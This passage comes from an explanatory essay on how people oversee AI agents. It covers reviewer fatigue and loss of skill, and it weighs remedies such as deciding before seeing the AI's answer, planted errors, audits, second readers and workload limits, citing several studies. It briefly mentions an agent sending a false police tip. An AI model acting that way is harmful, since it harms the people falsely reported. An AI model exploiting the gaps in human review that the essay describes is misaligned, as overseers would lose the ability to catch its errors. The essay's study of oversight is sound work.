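One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired or unskilled person can't make much use of a better log. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.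 They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers is a poor way to achieve alignment.

The argument is plausible, but some parts have better support than others. *Looks Fine to Me* gives good reason to think that skill matters for catching an agent's mistakes. It is less certain that supervising agents erodes the skill of people who already have it, because the evidence comes mostly from self-reports, older kinds of automation and short studies of other tasks. Nobody has yet followed a group of expert reviewers for several years and tested them along the way. The training loop is a prediction about how companies might use approval data, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility.

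Bodkin and colleagues report that AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had risen while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. Some people inside the companies describe reading less of the code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom they quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The fall in comments could also mean that the code is cleaner.

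### Remedies for reviewers

Most proposed remedies try to make the reviewer's judgement independent of the machine's answer. The simplest is to have the reviewer decide before seeing that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some made their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though people still followed many wrong suggestions. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

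Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Zillow gave up independent valuations by local real estate agents for that reason. The method is also hard to apply to AI agents, because a programmer who wrote the code first would not need the agent. A quicker version would be to write down, before opening the agent's work, which cases are most likely to go wrong. More attempts in Dissanayake's study failed at identifying those cases than at any other step, but the study did not test whether writing them down first would help.

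Planting errors keeps reviewers alert and measures how many errors get through. Airport security has long done this by projecting images of fictitious weapons on to X-rays of real bags. In laboratory searches of simulated luggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each one, helped people catch rare targets afterwards but also led to more false alarms.

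The effect may not last long with AI agents. When a silent fault came directly after one that had visibly failed the tests, Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one out of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the true drop is close to this, an employer would have to plant errors almost constantly. Longer-lasting feedback may work better, since the same participants fixed 28 percent of silent faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results. Practice could explain part of that gain.

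Measuring a reviewer's miss rate with planted errors takes a large number of them. A reviewer who misses two out of ten could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 percent, but the reviewer spends a lot of time on fake cases. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors, and someone has to remove any they miss before those errors do harm. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method, warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the scores against employees.

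Audits take a sample of finished work and examine it thoroughly. The chance of finding at least one error in a random sample is

1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

if the auditor recognises every error in it. With an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing one, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Audits are therefore good at revealing common faults and poor at catching rare ones. They also come after the event. An audit could have turned up the false police tip sooner, but could not have stopped the agent from sending it.

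Bodkin and colleagues want audits to test staff's understanding as well as the product. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of AI research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. This would give staff a strong reason to keep up with what their agents are doing. But the proposal is untested, and a team can understand a design and still overlook a fault in it. A company racing its competitors would also need outside pressure to accept an auditor who can halt its work.

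A second reader is the most expensive remedy because it doubles the labour, and it adds little if both readers start from the same AI answer. In breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram in much of Europe. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women that compared this standard practice with a more selective use of second readers. For half the women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the standard group, and the AI-supported group needed 44 percent fewer readings. The trial did not test whether a second reader corrects the AI, and a cancer with a low risk score gets one reader instead of two under this system. But like the 2026 meta-analysis, the trial suggests that dividing the work can do better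 than having everyone check everything.

All these methods take time, so they depend on limiting the number of cases per reviewer. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how primary-care clinicians in New York responded to automated reminders. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept one. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved more complicated patients, but the result is consistent with complaints about constant permission requests from AI agents.

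Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the load on reviewers. An employer can let the agent take harmless actions alone, group related changes into one review, enforce breaks, and share long tasks between shifts. They also advise against targets that reward the volume of output, since reviewers who are paid to approve quickly will do so. These measures are untested for AI agents, and each has an obvious drawback. Letting the agent act alone saves attention only if someone has correctly identified which actions are harmless, and a reviewer can miss one bad change in a large batch. A firm limit on volume is the hardest to keep, because the agent can always produce more and the employer has already paid for the work awaiting review.
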